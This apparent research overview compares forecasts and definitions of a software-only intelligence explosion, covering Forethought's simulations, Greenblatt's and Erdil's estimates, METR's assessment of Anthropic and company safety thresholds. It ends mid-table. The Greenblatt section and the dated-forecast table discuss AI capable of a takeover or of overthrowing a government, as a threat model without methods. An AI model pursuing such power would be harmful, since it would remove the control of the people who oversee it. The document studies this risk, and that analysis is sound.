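Davidson also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it is weaker than it seems, because the leading companies' own compute may have kept up with training runs better than the world's did. Also, if Ho is right about scale, part of the measured progress came from the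 growth in training runs, and that growth would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Finally, AI can improve in several ways, and Davidson thinks an explosion needs only one of them to avoid the bottleneck. Better scaffolding or training data might improve AI a lot without large experiments. Ho agrees that better data could be a way around the bottleneck, but gives examples of ideas that researchers would have missed if they had run only small experiments. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with one as small as GPT-2. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

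Taking these arguments into account, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Ho is the more sceptical of the two, but Ho's estimate falls within Davidson's range for a similar event.

### When more chips keep arriving

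Estimates that hold compute fixed, such as the 60% from Forethought, understate total progress because they leave out what new chips would add.

New chips also change what happens when the feedback loop is too weak to explode. On fixed chips, progress gradually fizzles out. If compute keeps growing, each year's new chips restart part of the loop. For a rough illustration, take the growth rates from OpenAI and an elasticity of one, and suppose that AI does all the research and that compute for experiments and for AI researchers both keep growing at 1.3 a year. If $g$ is the growth rate of software, the number of AI researchers grows at $g+1.3$, because both software and chips add to it. Progress then settles at the rate where

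$$g=0.96\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\times1.3+\tfrac{1}{3}(g+1.3)\right)$$

which gives a $g$ of about 1.8. Software would become about six times as efficient each year, compared with three times in the original data. The return to labour alone is only 0.32 here, nowhere near enough for an explosion on fixed chips.

That extra progress depends on new chips, so it doesn't count towards a *software* intelligence explosion. It also matters less over short periods. At a continuous growth rate of 1.3 a year, compute grows 3.7-fold in a year but only about 1.5-fold in four months, so new chips would do little to relieve a shortage of compute during a very fast explosion.

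### Experiments that could settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, so they propose experiments. One is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team discovers. If compute has a weight of two thirds and the elasticity of substitution is one, a team with a tenth of the usual compute should have about a fifth of the usual research input.

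Measuring the elasticity would also require varying team size. If doubling the staff gives a team with few chips the same proportional benefit as a team with many, the elasticity is close to one. If the team with few chips benefits much less, the elasticity is below one and the sceptics are probably right. Whitfill and Wu planned their own randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

Another proposal addresses the disagreement over frontier experiments. Researchers could take many algorithms that work in small training runs and test how many still work in large ones, and how accurately the small runs predict the size of the gain. Reliable predictions from very small runs would support Davidson, especially if AI researchers were better than human ones at making them. However, a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

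Ho and Whitfill would also measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. They think an explosion would be less likely if most of that progress comes from data, although AI might be able to improve the data too.

AI companies could supply some of the evidence without running new experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill based their figure of two thirds on a single year of OpenAI's budget, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume a fixed ratio of one third. The reported data would replace both the one-year budget and the assumed ratio.

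## Forecasts of whether and when it will happen

Some researchers have also said how probable they personally consider a software intelligence explosion. Their figures may mean that an explosion is possible, that it will happen, or that it will happen by a certain date. For the same event and the same assumptions, the probabilities can only go down:

$$P(\text{possible})\ge P(\text{happens})\ge P(\text{happens by a given date})$$

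"Possible" here means that the technology would allow an explosion if a company went ahead with one. Nobody knows yet whether the technology would allow one, so it makes sense to put a probability on that. Even if an explosion is possible, governments could prevent it, or it could come after the deadline.

### Greenblatt's three figures

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given figures for both possibility and occurrence. They come from a post by Greenblatt and Mallen and the discussion below it, which date from about the beginning of 2025. (Greenblatt treats DeepSeek-V3, a model released in the last week of 2024, as recent.)

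| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A software-only singularity is feasible | none stated | roughly 50% |
| AI capable of a takeover is feasible without AI first greatly expanding chip production | AI that dominates top human experts arrives before 2040 | about 75% |
| Developers actually build takeover-capable AI that way | probably the same | about 60% |

A software-only singularity is faster-than-exponential growth that comes only from AI adding research labour, with the compute for research held fixed. To count towards the 50% forecast, it has to raise effective compute more than 500-fold above trend. Greenblatt thought software was improving 3- to 4-fold a year, so this is about five years of software progress on top of the usual amount. The forecast has no deadline, but if it all happened in one year, software would have to become about 1,750 times better (3.5 from the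 trend multiplied by 500 from the explosion).

The other two figures are for a different event. Greenblatt and Mallen wanted to know whether a company could build dangerously powerful AI before AI had visibly transformed the economy. Expanding chip production more than tenfold above its long-run trend would mean waiting for new factories, and would also show the world how powerful AI had become and give suppliers and their governments a say in what happened next. A company could avoid all of this if it didn't need the extra chips.

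An explosion is only one way to do that. If the 50% and 75% estimates depend on the same condition, at least 25 percentage points of the 75 must come from cases where no software-only singularity is feasible. For example, automation could give software progress a single large boost without runaway feedback, or researchers could find one very large algorithmic improvement. The company could also buy more of the chips that existing factories can make. AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, so there was room for a few doublings without new factories.

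So neither the 75% nor the 60% is a probability of a software intelligence explosion. Both also depend on an awkward definition of takeover-capable AI: AI that would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding at a takeover, perhaps with human allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. One reader pointed out that existing AI might already qualify, since a company or country with no competitors in AI would have an enormous advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic but thought the reader's alternatives were worse. The post also warns that the numbers could easily change on reflection.

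### Why 60% and not 75%

Another reader asked what explained the gap between the two figures. It could have come from the condition, if Greenblatt doubted that AI would dominate top experts before 2040, or from the word "feasibility". The reader guessed it was the latter.

The arithmetic fits both explanations. If both figures have the same condition, takeover-capable AI gets built this way in 80% of the cases where that is feasible, because 60 is 80% of 75. If the 60% is unconditional and developers always do what is feasible, expert-dominating AI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2040 (ignoring anything that happens later). The remaining 20% chance is enough to explain the difference between the figures, so this explanation doesn't require Greenblatt to consider such AI unlikely before 2040, as the reader thought it would.

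The post supports the reader's guess. It gives 60% because expanding chip production is slow and difficult, so a developer who can manage without it probably will. That is a reason to expect a software intelligence explosion if one is feasible, and 80% is a natural number for "probably". Greenblatt's reply focused on the larger disagreement over whether a software-only singularity is likely in the first place.

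The 15-point gap leaves little room for a long pause or strict regulation, so someone who expects either could accept the 75% and still put the last figure far below 60%.

### A corrected calculation

The reader who asked about the gap also doubted that runaway software progress would begin. The reader argued that software, chips and spending had always grown together, and that software had always improved faster than chip production grew, so the historical trend already included software's faster growth.

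Greenblatt answered with growth rates. Software was improving about 3.5-fold a year, while hardware was growing 4-fold and research labour, discounted for people working in parallel, 1.6-fold. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. Greenblatt then calculated that doubling the labour would make software progress 2.3 times as fast. In this calculation, a software-only singularity is feasible if that figure is above 2.

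A third reader found a mistake. Greenblatt had divided a year's progress by a year's growth in inputs, so the answer would have been different for a period of six months. Dividing the growth *rates* avoids this:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{\ln 3.5}{0.4\ln 4+0.6\ln 1.6}\approx1.5$$

If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour grows, so the return to labour is $0.6\times1.5=0.9$, slightly too low for an explosion. If software improves fourfold a year, the return is 0.99. Greenblatt acknowledged the error and thought the correction was right.

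But the corrected figure assumes that software twice as efficient supplies only twice as much research labour. Davidson, who had joined the discussion, argued for two doublings of labour instead, as in Forethought's estimate, and Greenblatt came to find this more likely. That doubles the return to 1.8. (Davidson was counting copies of an AI, however, while Greenblatt's measure of labour has a discount for working in parallel. With the same discount, the return is about 1.3.)

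The weight on compute matters just as much. At the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill later estimated, the return would be about 0.8 even with the full two doublings. Greenblatt noted the mistake in the post but kept the 50% estimate. That seems reasonable, since defensible inputs give returns both above and below one.

### Surveys and interviews

Greenblatt's figures are one person's opinion. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in 2024. They asked what would follow human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for instance tenfold, within two years afterward.

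The condition for this 20% is far more demanding than full automation of AI research because it also covers physical work. The event being forecast also differs from a software intelligence explosion because it concerns technology in general. It would include a boom that depended on new chips but exclude an explosion in AI software that took several years to affect other fields. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the reasoning models and coding agents that led to most of the recent changes of opinion.

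The researchers interviewed for Forethought's speed-up range didn't give a probability either. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, they expected a shortage of compute for experiments even with abundant AI labour. They estimated how fast progress would be after automation, but not whether it would keep accelerating.

### What the evidence from Anthropic changed

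Most of the forecasts from November 2026 respond to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

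Outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the size of this help from the doubled rate of progress. Training compute didn't start growing faster, so software must account for the whole increase. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Experiments need compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress,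 or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a labour gain of about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt's 50% was about whether the acceleration will compound.

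Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes up that question separately from the question of dates. He made a large update towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only a moderate one towards progress accelerating afterwards. He goes through the feedback loop in three steps:

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** This step looks much stronger than he had thought. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and he hadn't expected that to produce so much extra labour.
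- **More labour produces more research.** This looks only slightly stronger. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and Davidson finds that more plausible than the extreme view.
- **More research produces better AI.** This looks a bit stronger, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier rather than from AI labour.

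Davidson thinks that even someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration can't dismiss the evidence. Unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster, speeding up progress without much extra labour would mean that each unit of research achieves more than people thought, which would strengthen the last step.

Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way" and gives no new probability. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. His distinction matters for the other November forecasts because a forecaster can move a date several years earlier without thinking an explosion is any more likely once full automation arrives.

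### Forecasts with a date

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | within a year | 1 in 3 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | in 2027 | above 50% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | in 2027 | somewhat below 50% |
| AI Futures Project | AI that dominates top experts (TED-AI) | before 2028 | 35–65% |
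| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | before 2029 | above 50% |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel's summary | The same | before 2029 | around 20% |
| Ege Erdil, in his own words | Software-only singularity | next three years | 10–20% |

Only the last row of the table is restricted to software. The other rows allow for progress from additional chips, and four of them concern a level of ability that AI could reach without an explosion. Lifland and colleagues say in the title of their November update that it looks as though the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027, but their probabilities are for the two milestones in the table.

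Erdil's two figures come from the same conversation. Patel introduced the debate as a disagreement about "some intelligence explosion" before 2029, which was then 25 months away. Erdil described a feedback loop running on a fixed pool of compute, with roughly fixed data apart from what AI generates. The loop would have to continue for many orders of magnitude and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil said the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in that and gave it "maybe" a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel then asked Kokotajlo about the same 10–20% as if it were the probability of "extreme superintelligence".

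Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance by late 2029. This range is close to Patel's 20%, but it covers a longer period, which should make it higher, and a narrower event, which should make it lower.

Kokotajlo's figure covers both when AI research is fully automated and what happens afterwards. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down.

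Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation implies an unusual spread of probability. If an explosion before 2029 would also bring full automation, about 20 of the 50 percentage points before 2040 fall in the next two years, or roughly ten a year. The other 30 are spread over the following eleven years or so, at fewer than three a year. Erdil therefore seems to expect either an explosion soon or a much slower path, with doubts about compute and data making the slower path more likely. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, they expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. If that means about the same as full automation, Erdil's median became about fifteen years earlier in nineteen months.

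Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives the nearest deadline. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that his 1 in 3 estimate assumes the current trajectory continues, "absent any slowing down". The event he forecasts resembles Greenblatt's takeover-capable AI, but his estimate covers one year and allows for any amount of new chip production.

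Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this will lead to so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. His date therefore depends on both early automation of AI research and rapid progress afterward, and he gives no separate probability for either.

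Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027 but not much more cautious about 2028. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also distinguishes several things that people mean by "timelines", including when an AI with particular abilities arrives, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In an explosion, these dates could be weeks or years apart, so two people who agree on when AI research becomes automated may still disagree about all the other dates.

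## How the definition of explosion changes the number

Researchers use "explosion" in three main ways in published estimates. Some mean that the returns to research, $r$, are above one, so progress keeps getting faster on the same chips. Others mean a stated amount of progress in a stated time, such as three years' worth in one year. The AI Futures Project asks how soon superintelligence follows an earlier milestone.

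Estimating $r$ is useful because researchers can do it before any company has fully automated its research. Those who estimate it, such as Tadepalli, want to know whether the software loop can sustain itself and which data would help settle the question. But $r$ alone is not enough to predict how soon anything dramatic would happen.

The amount of progress per year matters more to people who worry about having time to react. Chan and colleagues use an example from biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If AI makes several years' worth of progress in six months, people have the same trouble keeping up whether or not progress is still accelerating at the end.

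Defining an explosion as reaching superintelligence by a deadline suits people who mainly worry about losing control of AI, or about one company or country gaining overwhelming power. Those dangers depend on what AI can do, which years of progress measure only indirectly.

### Speeding up is different from being fast

Forethought's formula for successive doublings of software makes it easy to compare $r$ with the amount of progress in a year. If $r$ stays constant, which means ignoring the limits of software, each doubling takes $q$ times as long as the last, where

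$$q=2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

and $p$, the effect of parallel labour, has a median of 0.3.

With chips fixed, three years of total progress takes six years' worth of software progress. Forethought assumes four doublings a year, so that is 24 doublings.

These are doublings in the usefulness of software, measured in copies of an AI researcher, not doublings of effective compute. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years, which is only ten doublings. Putting ten into the formula would give times less than half as long as the right ones. Forethought counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, so 24 doublings of software make training $2^{12}$, or about 4,000, times as efficient. That is four times the thousandfold figure, but the inputs are rounded and the difference is small for a model this rough.

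Now suppose $r$ is 1.1 and full automation only doubles the pace of software progress. The first doubling takes 1.5 months, and $q$ is about 0.981. The 24 doublings take

$$1.5\times\frac{1-0.981^{24}}{1-0.981}\approx29\text{ months}$$

(using the unrounded $q$). Progress accelerates the whole time, yet AI improves only about 1.2 times as fast as it did before.

If $r$ is 0.9 and full automation makes software progress 16 times as fast, the first doubling takes 0.1875 months, or less than six days. $q$ is about 1.023, so each doubling takes a little longer than the last. But all 24 take only

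$$0.1875\times\frac{1.023^{24}-1}{1.023-1}\approx6\text{ months}$$

The 29-month case is an explosion if the definition is based on $r$, and the 6-month case is an explosion if the definition requires three years of progress in one year. Neither case meets both definitions. Feedback eventually makes the accelerating case's doublings shorter than the other case's, but only after about 50 of its doublings, which take four years.

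The same formula gives the initial speed-up that produces three years of progress in exactly one year:

| Returns to research, $r$ | Initial speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3.6 | 1.7 |

Forethought's simulation draws the speed-up from between 2 and 32, so no draw is fast enough when $r$ is 0.6, and every draw is when $r$ is 3.6. For values of $r$ in between, the outcome depends on both $r$ and the speed-up.

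The 58% of the simulation's draws that start with $r$ above one are mostly, but not entirely, the same draws as the 57% that produce three years of progress in one. Applying the formula to Forethought's ranges, with $p$ fixed at 0.3 and no limit on software, gives roughly this split:

| | Three years of progress in one year | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ above one | 52% | 6% |
| $r$ below one | 7% | 35% |

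The two definitions classify 13% of draws differently, but the totals nearly match because the differences happen to be about equally common in each direction. (The fast draws add up to 59% here, rather than the simulation's 57%, because of the simplifications.) The totals would be further apart with a different range for the speed-up. For instance, if full automation never made software progress more than four times as fast, the share of draws with $r$ above one would still be 58%, but far fewer draws would reach three years of progress in one year.

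### Acceleration that ends

An $r$ above one at full automation doesn't guarantee much acceleration, because $r$ falls as software improves. In Forethought's simulation, if $r$ starts at 1.1 and software is 88 doublings (11 years of total progress) from its limit, each doubling lowers $r$ by 0.0125, so $r$ reaches one after only eight doublings.

This changes the 29-month case a lot. Progress speeds up for eight doublings and then slows down, and by the eighteenth it is slower than at the start. All 24 doublings take about 36 months, the same as they would at the starting pace.

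Tadepalli's definition excludes such cases. It requires each percentage increase in the level of technology to raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however advanced the technology becomes. None of Forethought's runs would be an explosion by this definition, even those that make ten years of progress in one year before reaching the limit, because $r$ falls to zero at the limit in every run.

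If physical limits eventually push $r$ below one, an explosion in Tadepalli's sense can't literally happen. The definition still works as a test of whether the feedback is strong enough while those limits are far away, which is a sensible way to read the 49%. But it doesn't specify how much progress would come before the limits mattered.

A stricter definition is a mathematical singularity, in which technology becomes infinitely advanced by a definite date. In Tadepalli's model the long-run condition and the singularity always occur together, but Ord shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on. Growth accelerates forever, but the measure is finite on every future date. Tadepalli's condition would exclude this case too, because each doubling of the measure would raise the growth rate by a smaller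 percentage than the last.

Ord thinks that once the time needed to produce each new generation of AI can't get any shorter, growth could settle at a steady exponential rate far above today's and later level off. During the steady phase, the growth rate would no longer be rising, but AI would be improving faster than ever before. Any estimate of when the danger is greatest therefore needs to consider the pace during that phase as well as the acceleration before it.

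### Years of progress in months

Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less, but they give no probability for one. They say a precise definition is tricky and leave it for future work.

The definition is mainly about speed, but a note to the paper adds that acceleration must be self-sustaining, meaning that AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. A strict reading excludes the case in which three years of progress took six months but each doubling was slower than the last. If "years into months" meant three years of progress in one year, only the 52% of draws in the top left of the table above would meet both requirements.

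They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 1.5 years, assuming that $r$ stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and that no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

The 1.5 years comes from one set of average inputs, with an $r$ of about 1.4, rather than from the whole range. Software has to double about 8.5 times for the pace to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, the first taking 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before:

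$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76}\approx17\text{ months}$$

If the effect of duplicated work, $\lambda$, stays at 1.40, an $r$ of 1.2 gives about 27 months and an $r$ of 1.9 gives about 11 months.

Software progress is ten times as fast as before by the end of the 17 months, but it averages about 2.4 times its old speed over the whole period. The nine doublings would have taken about 40 months at the old pace. The last six months contain about two years' worth of progress at that pace, which plausibly counts as compressing years into months, while the first six contain less than eight months' worth.

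The calculation also has no initial speed-up. Software starts out improving at today's pace, and all the acceleration comes from feedback. In Forethought's simulation, by contrast, most of the first year's progress comes from the jump in research labour at full automation. Adding such a jump to the calculation by Chan and colleagues would shorten the 17 months considerably. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which would lengthen that time or prevent the acceleration altogether.

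The result depends heavily on $r$ staying constant. Continuing the same sum forever gives a total of 19 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the roughly seven weeks after the ninth, which should not be taken literally. The tenfold pace comes shortly before those seven weeks, when software is already about 500 times better than at the start, and $r$ may have fallen by then.

### From effective compute to superintelligence

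A forecast of superintelligence requires a forecast of software progress, plus an estimate of how much better AI becomes at intellectual work when its software improves by a given amount.

Forethought does this with an estimate by Greenblatt. A million-fold increase in effective compute, equal to six years of progress at the recent rate, might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI to run, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would then have 30 million superintelligent ones. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

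The AI Futures Project requires a lead of twice a gap of that kind to call an AI researcher superintelligent. If the lead grows evenly with each tenfold increase in effective compute, four years of progress would be enough. If it grows half as fast, it would take eight. Forethought's simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in the first year and an 18% chance of at least ten, so this assumption could move the probability across much of the range between 18% and 57%.

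The simulation may need more than four years of progress because it begins with AI only as good as the researchers it replaces, while Greenblatt's illustration begins with AI as good as top experts. Some of the progress would go into closing that gap.

Nobody has direct evidence on AI far better than people, and Forethought mentions possible errors in both directions. AI may have to spend a lot of compute producing its own training data, which would make each increase in effective compute worth less than in the past. A new kind of architecture could make each increase worth more.

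Ord objects, more basically, that intelligence has no agreed scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale that chess players use, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Researchers could likewise describe the same AI progress as steady or accelerating, depending on the measure.

Ord also doubts that effective compute alone leads to superintelligence. Even with unlimited effective compute, an AI trained by current methods might be worse than people at work whose results a computer can't check. An infinite time horizon on METR's tests wouldn't prove superintelligence, because it would only mean that the AI never fails at the kinds of tasks in those tests.

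A software intelligence explosion could happen without superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it, because that definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Superintelligence could also arrive without a software intelligence explosion, since companies could reach it slowly or with the help of new chips.

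Forethought directly compares its results with one forecast of superintelligence, *AI 2027*. By a rough calculation, its simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. This is close to the 18% chance it gives for ten years of progress in one year, and much lower than the 57% chance it gives for three years of progress in one year.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

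Two leading AI companies have also had to decide how much acceleration counts, because their safety policies require precautions once AI speeds up research enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, sets a threshold that a company can reach in two ways. Its AI could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, with automation plausibly a major reason and further acceleration likely.

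Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic measures this against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two years' worth of progress is an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows threefold, software has to improve 27-fold in the year, which is three times its normal rate on a logarithmic scale. With no new chips, software would have to improve 81-fold, or four times its normal rate.

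Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the progress in AI's overall abilities. The difference is large because, with Forethought's median inputs, twice as many researchers would make software progress only about 23% faster and total progress about 12% faster.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, sets a higher threshold for pace. AI reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, even for a model that OpenAI doesn't plan to release. This threshold may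 no longer be current, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The table compares these bars with Forethought's. It assumes that software normally supplies half of all progress and that its pace stays constant after the initial speed-up.

| Pace of total AI progress | Who uses it | Software speed-up needed if chips keep growing | Needed with fixed chips | Share of Forethought's draws that reach the fixed-chip figure |
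|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 times | Forethought | 5 | 6 | 60% |
| 5 times | OpenAI | 9 | 10 | 42% |
| 10 times | Forethought | 19 | 20 | 17% |

Raising the threshold from twice the usual pace to ten times lowers the share in the last column from 75% to 17%, without any change in beliefs about AI. These shares aren't probabilities that a company will cross its threshold, because they apply only after full automation and the companies measure from different baselines.

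Anthropic may reach its threshold for pace, a doubling of its rate of progress, well before full automation. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, yet Davidson was still unsure afterwards whether an explosion would follow. A doubling is more useful as an early warning than as a definition of an explosion.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can measure OpenAI's bar, because OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models or say how many months "several" is. The post proposes stopping instead when METR's time horizon passes two months. That would limit ability rather than pace, so it wouldn't need a baseline. But METR distrusts its own measurements beyond 16 hours, and two months of work is about twenty times that long.

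## Putting the estimates on a common basis

The main estimates differ on nearly every point that matters for comparing them:

| Estimate | Event | Assumes | Holds fixed | Time allowed | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 60% | Three years of AI progress in one year, from software alone | Full automation, no pauses | Compute | One year, at any date | Belief based on simulations |
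| Lifland, AI Futures Project, 30% | Superintelligence | An Automated Coder | Nothing | One year from the Automated Coder | Belief based on simulations |
| AI Futures Project, 38% | Taste-only singularity | Full automation | Compute and coding labour | No limit | Share of simulations |
| Tadepalli, 49% | Growth that keeps accelerating | Automation that never quite finishes | Compute and human labour | No limit | Share of simulations |
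| Greenblatt, 50% | A software-only singularity is feasible | None stated | Compute for research | No limit | Belief |
| Erdil, 10–20% | About ten years of progress in six months | None stated | Compute | Until late 2029 | Belief |
| Kokotajlo, above 50% | Explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Nobody substantially slows the companies | Nothing | Before 2029 | Belief |

If we have a probability that full automation arrives by a given date, we can use arithmetic to adjust for two of these differences, the assumption of full automation and the time allowed. Arithmetic helps much less with the other differences.

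### From a conditional probability to a dated one

Let $E$ be an explosion by some date, and let $A$ be full automation early enough for that explosion to happen in time. Then

$$P(E)=P(E\mid A)\,P(A)+P(E\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

"Early enough" is easy to get wrong. Forethought's event can take a year, so full automation in December 2028 comes too late for most explosions with a deadline at the end of 2028. Anyone using the 60% for that deadline should take $A$ to be full automation by the end of 2027. (The answer is then a little low, because it misses explosions that start in 2028 and need only a few months.)

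The second term is zero if the event can't happen without full automation. That assumption is safe for superintelligence, since a superintelligent AI could presumably do AI research, but less safe for three years of progress in one year, which might come from AI that does most but not all of the research. In Tadepalli's model full automation never happens, so the second term is the whole probability.

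Over a short window, even a small chance of an explosion without full automation can matter. Suppose full automation has a 20% chance of arriving in time and would lead to an explosion 70% of the time, so the first term is 14 percentage points. If the chance of an explosion without full automation is only 5%, the second term adds another 4 points, because it applies to the other 80% of cases. Leaving out the second term would lower the total by more than a fifth.

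### When full automation might arrive

Recent forecasts of $A$ cover more than a decade, partly because they are for different milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Research projects that take people several months | Mid-2028, if the trend since 2024 continues |
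| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development | Median of late 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Halstead's figures are out of date, since Halstead also signed the November forecast. Kokotajlo changed his forecast just as quickly. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

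Such changes alter the probability of an explosion by a given date even if nobody learns anything new about explosions. A reader who accepted Forethought's 60% and Kokotajlo's August figure would have put the chance of three years of progress in one year by the end of 2029 at about 30%. With the November forecast, the same reader should put the chance by the end of 2028 at 30% or more.

METR's model shows why it is necessary to check the milestone before multiplying probabilities. Thomas Kwa built it in about 15 hours as a simpler and deliberately conservative alternative to the AI Futures Model. In the model, human researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI can do a share $f$ of the tasks, each remaining task gets $1/(1-f)$ times as many people as before, or 100 times as many at 99% automation. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching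 100% without reaching it.

Kwa's model starts from guesses that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026 and that software was improving fivefold a year. After experimenting with this and similar models, Kwa thinks any reasonable one will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

The model can provide $P(A)$ but not $P(E\mid A)$. It leaves out superhuman research taste, and software in the model grows very fast but more slowly than exponentially.

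METR's milestone of 99% automation also comes earlier than Forethought's starting point. Forethought assumes 900 times as much research labour, which requires 99.9% automation in METR's formula. With METR's inputs, going from 99% to 99.9% automation requires between 27 and 10,000 times as much effective compute.

METR also gives labour much less weight, between 12% and 35% of the combined contribution of labour and compute to research, compared with half in Forethought's simulation. With METR's weights, 900 times as much labour would make software progress between 2 and 11 times as fast, with a typical value of about 4. Forethought's simulation needs progress to be about 6 times as fast to produce three years of progress in one year when $r$ is one. Someone who takes the date from METR and the 60% from Forethought therefore combines two incompatible views of how much AI labour would help.

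### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. For simplicity, the example places any explosion in the same period as the automation that causes it.

| Full automation arrives | Probability | Chance that an explosion follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
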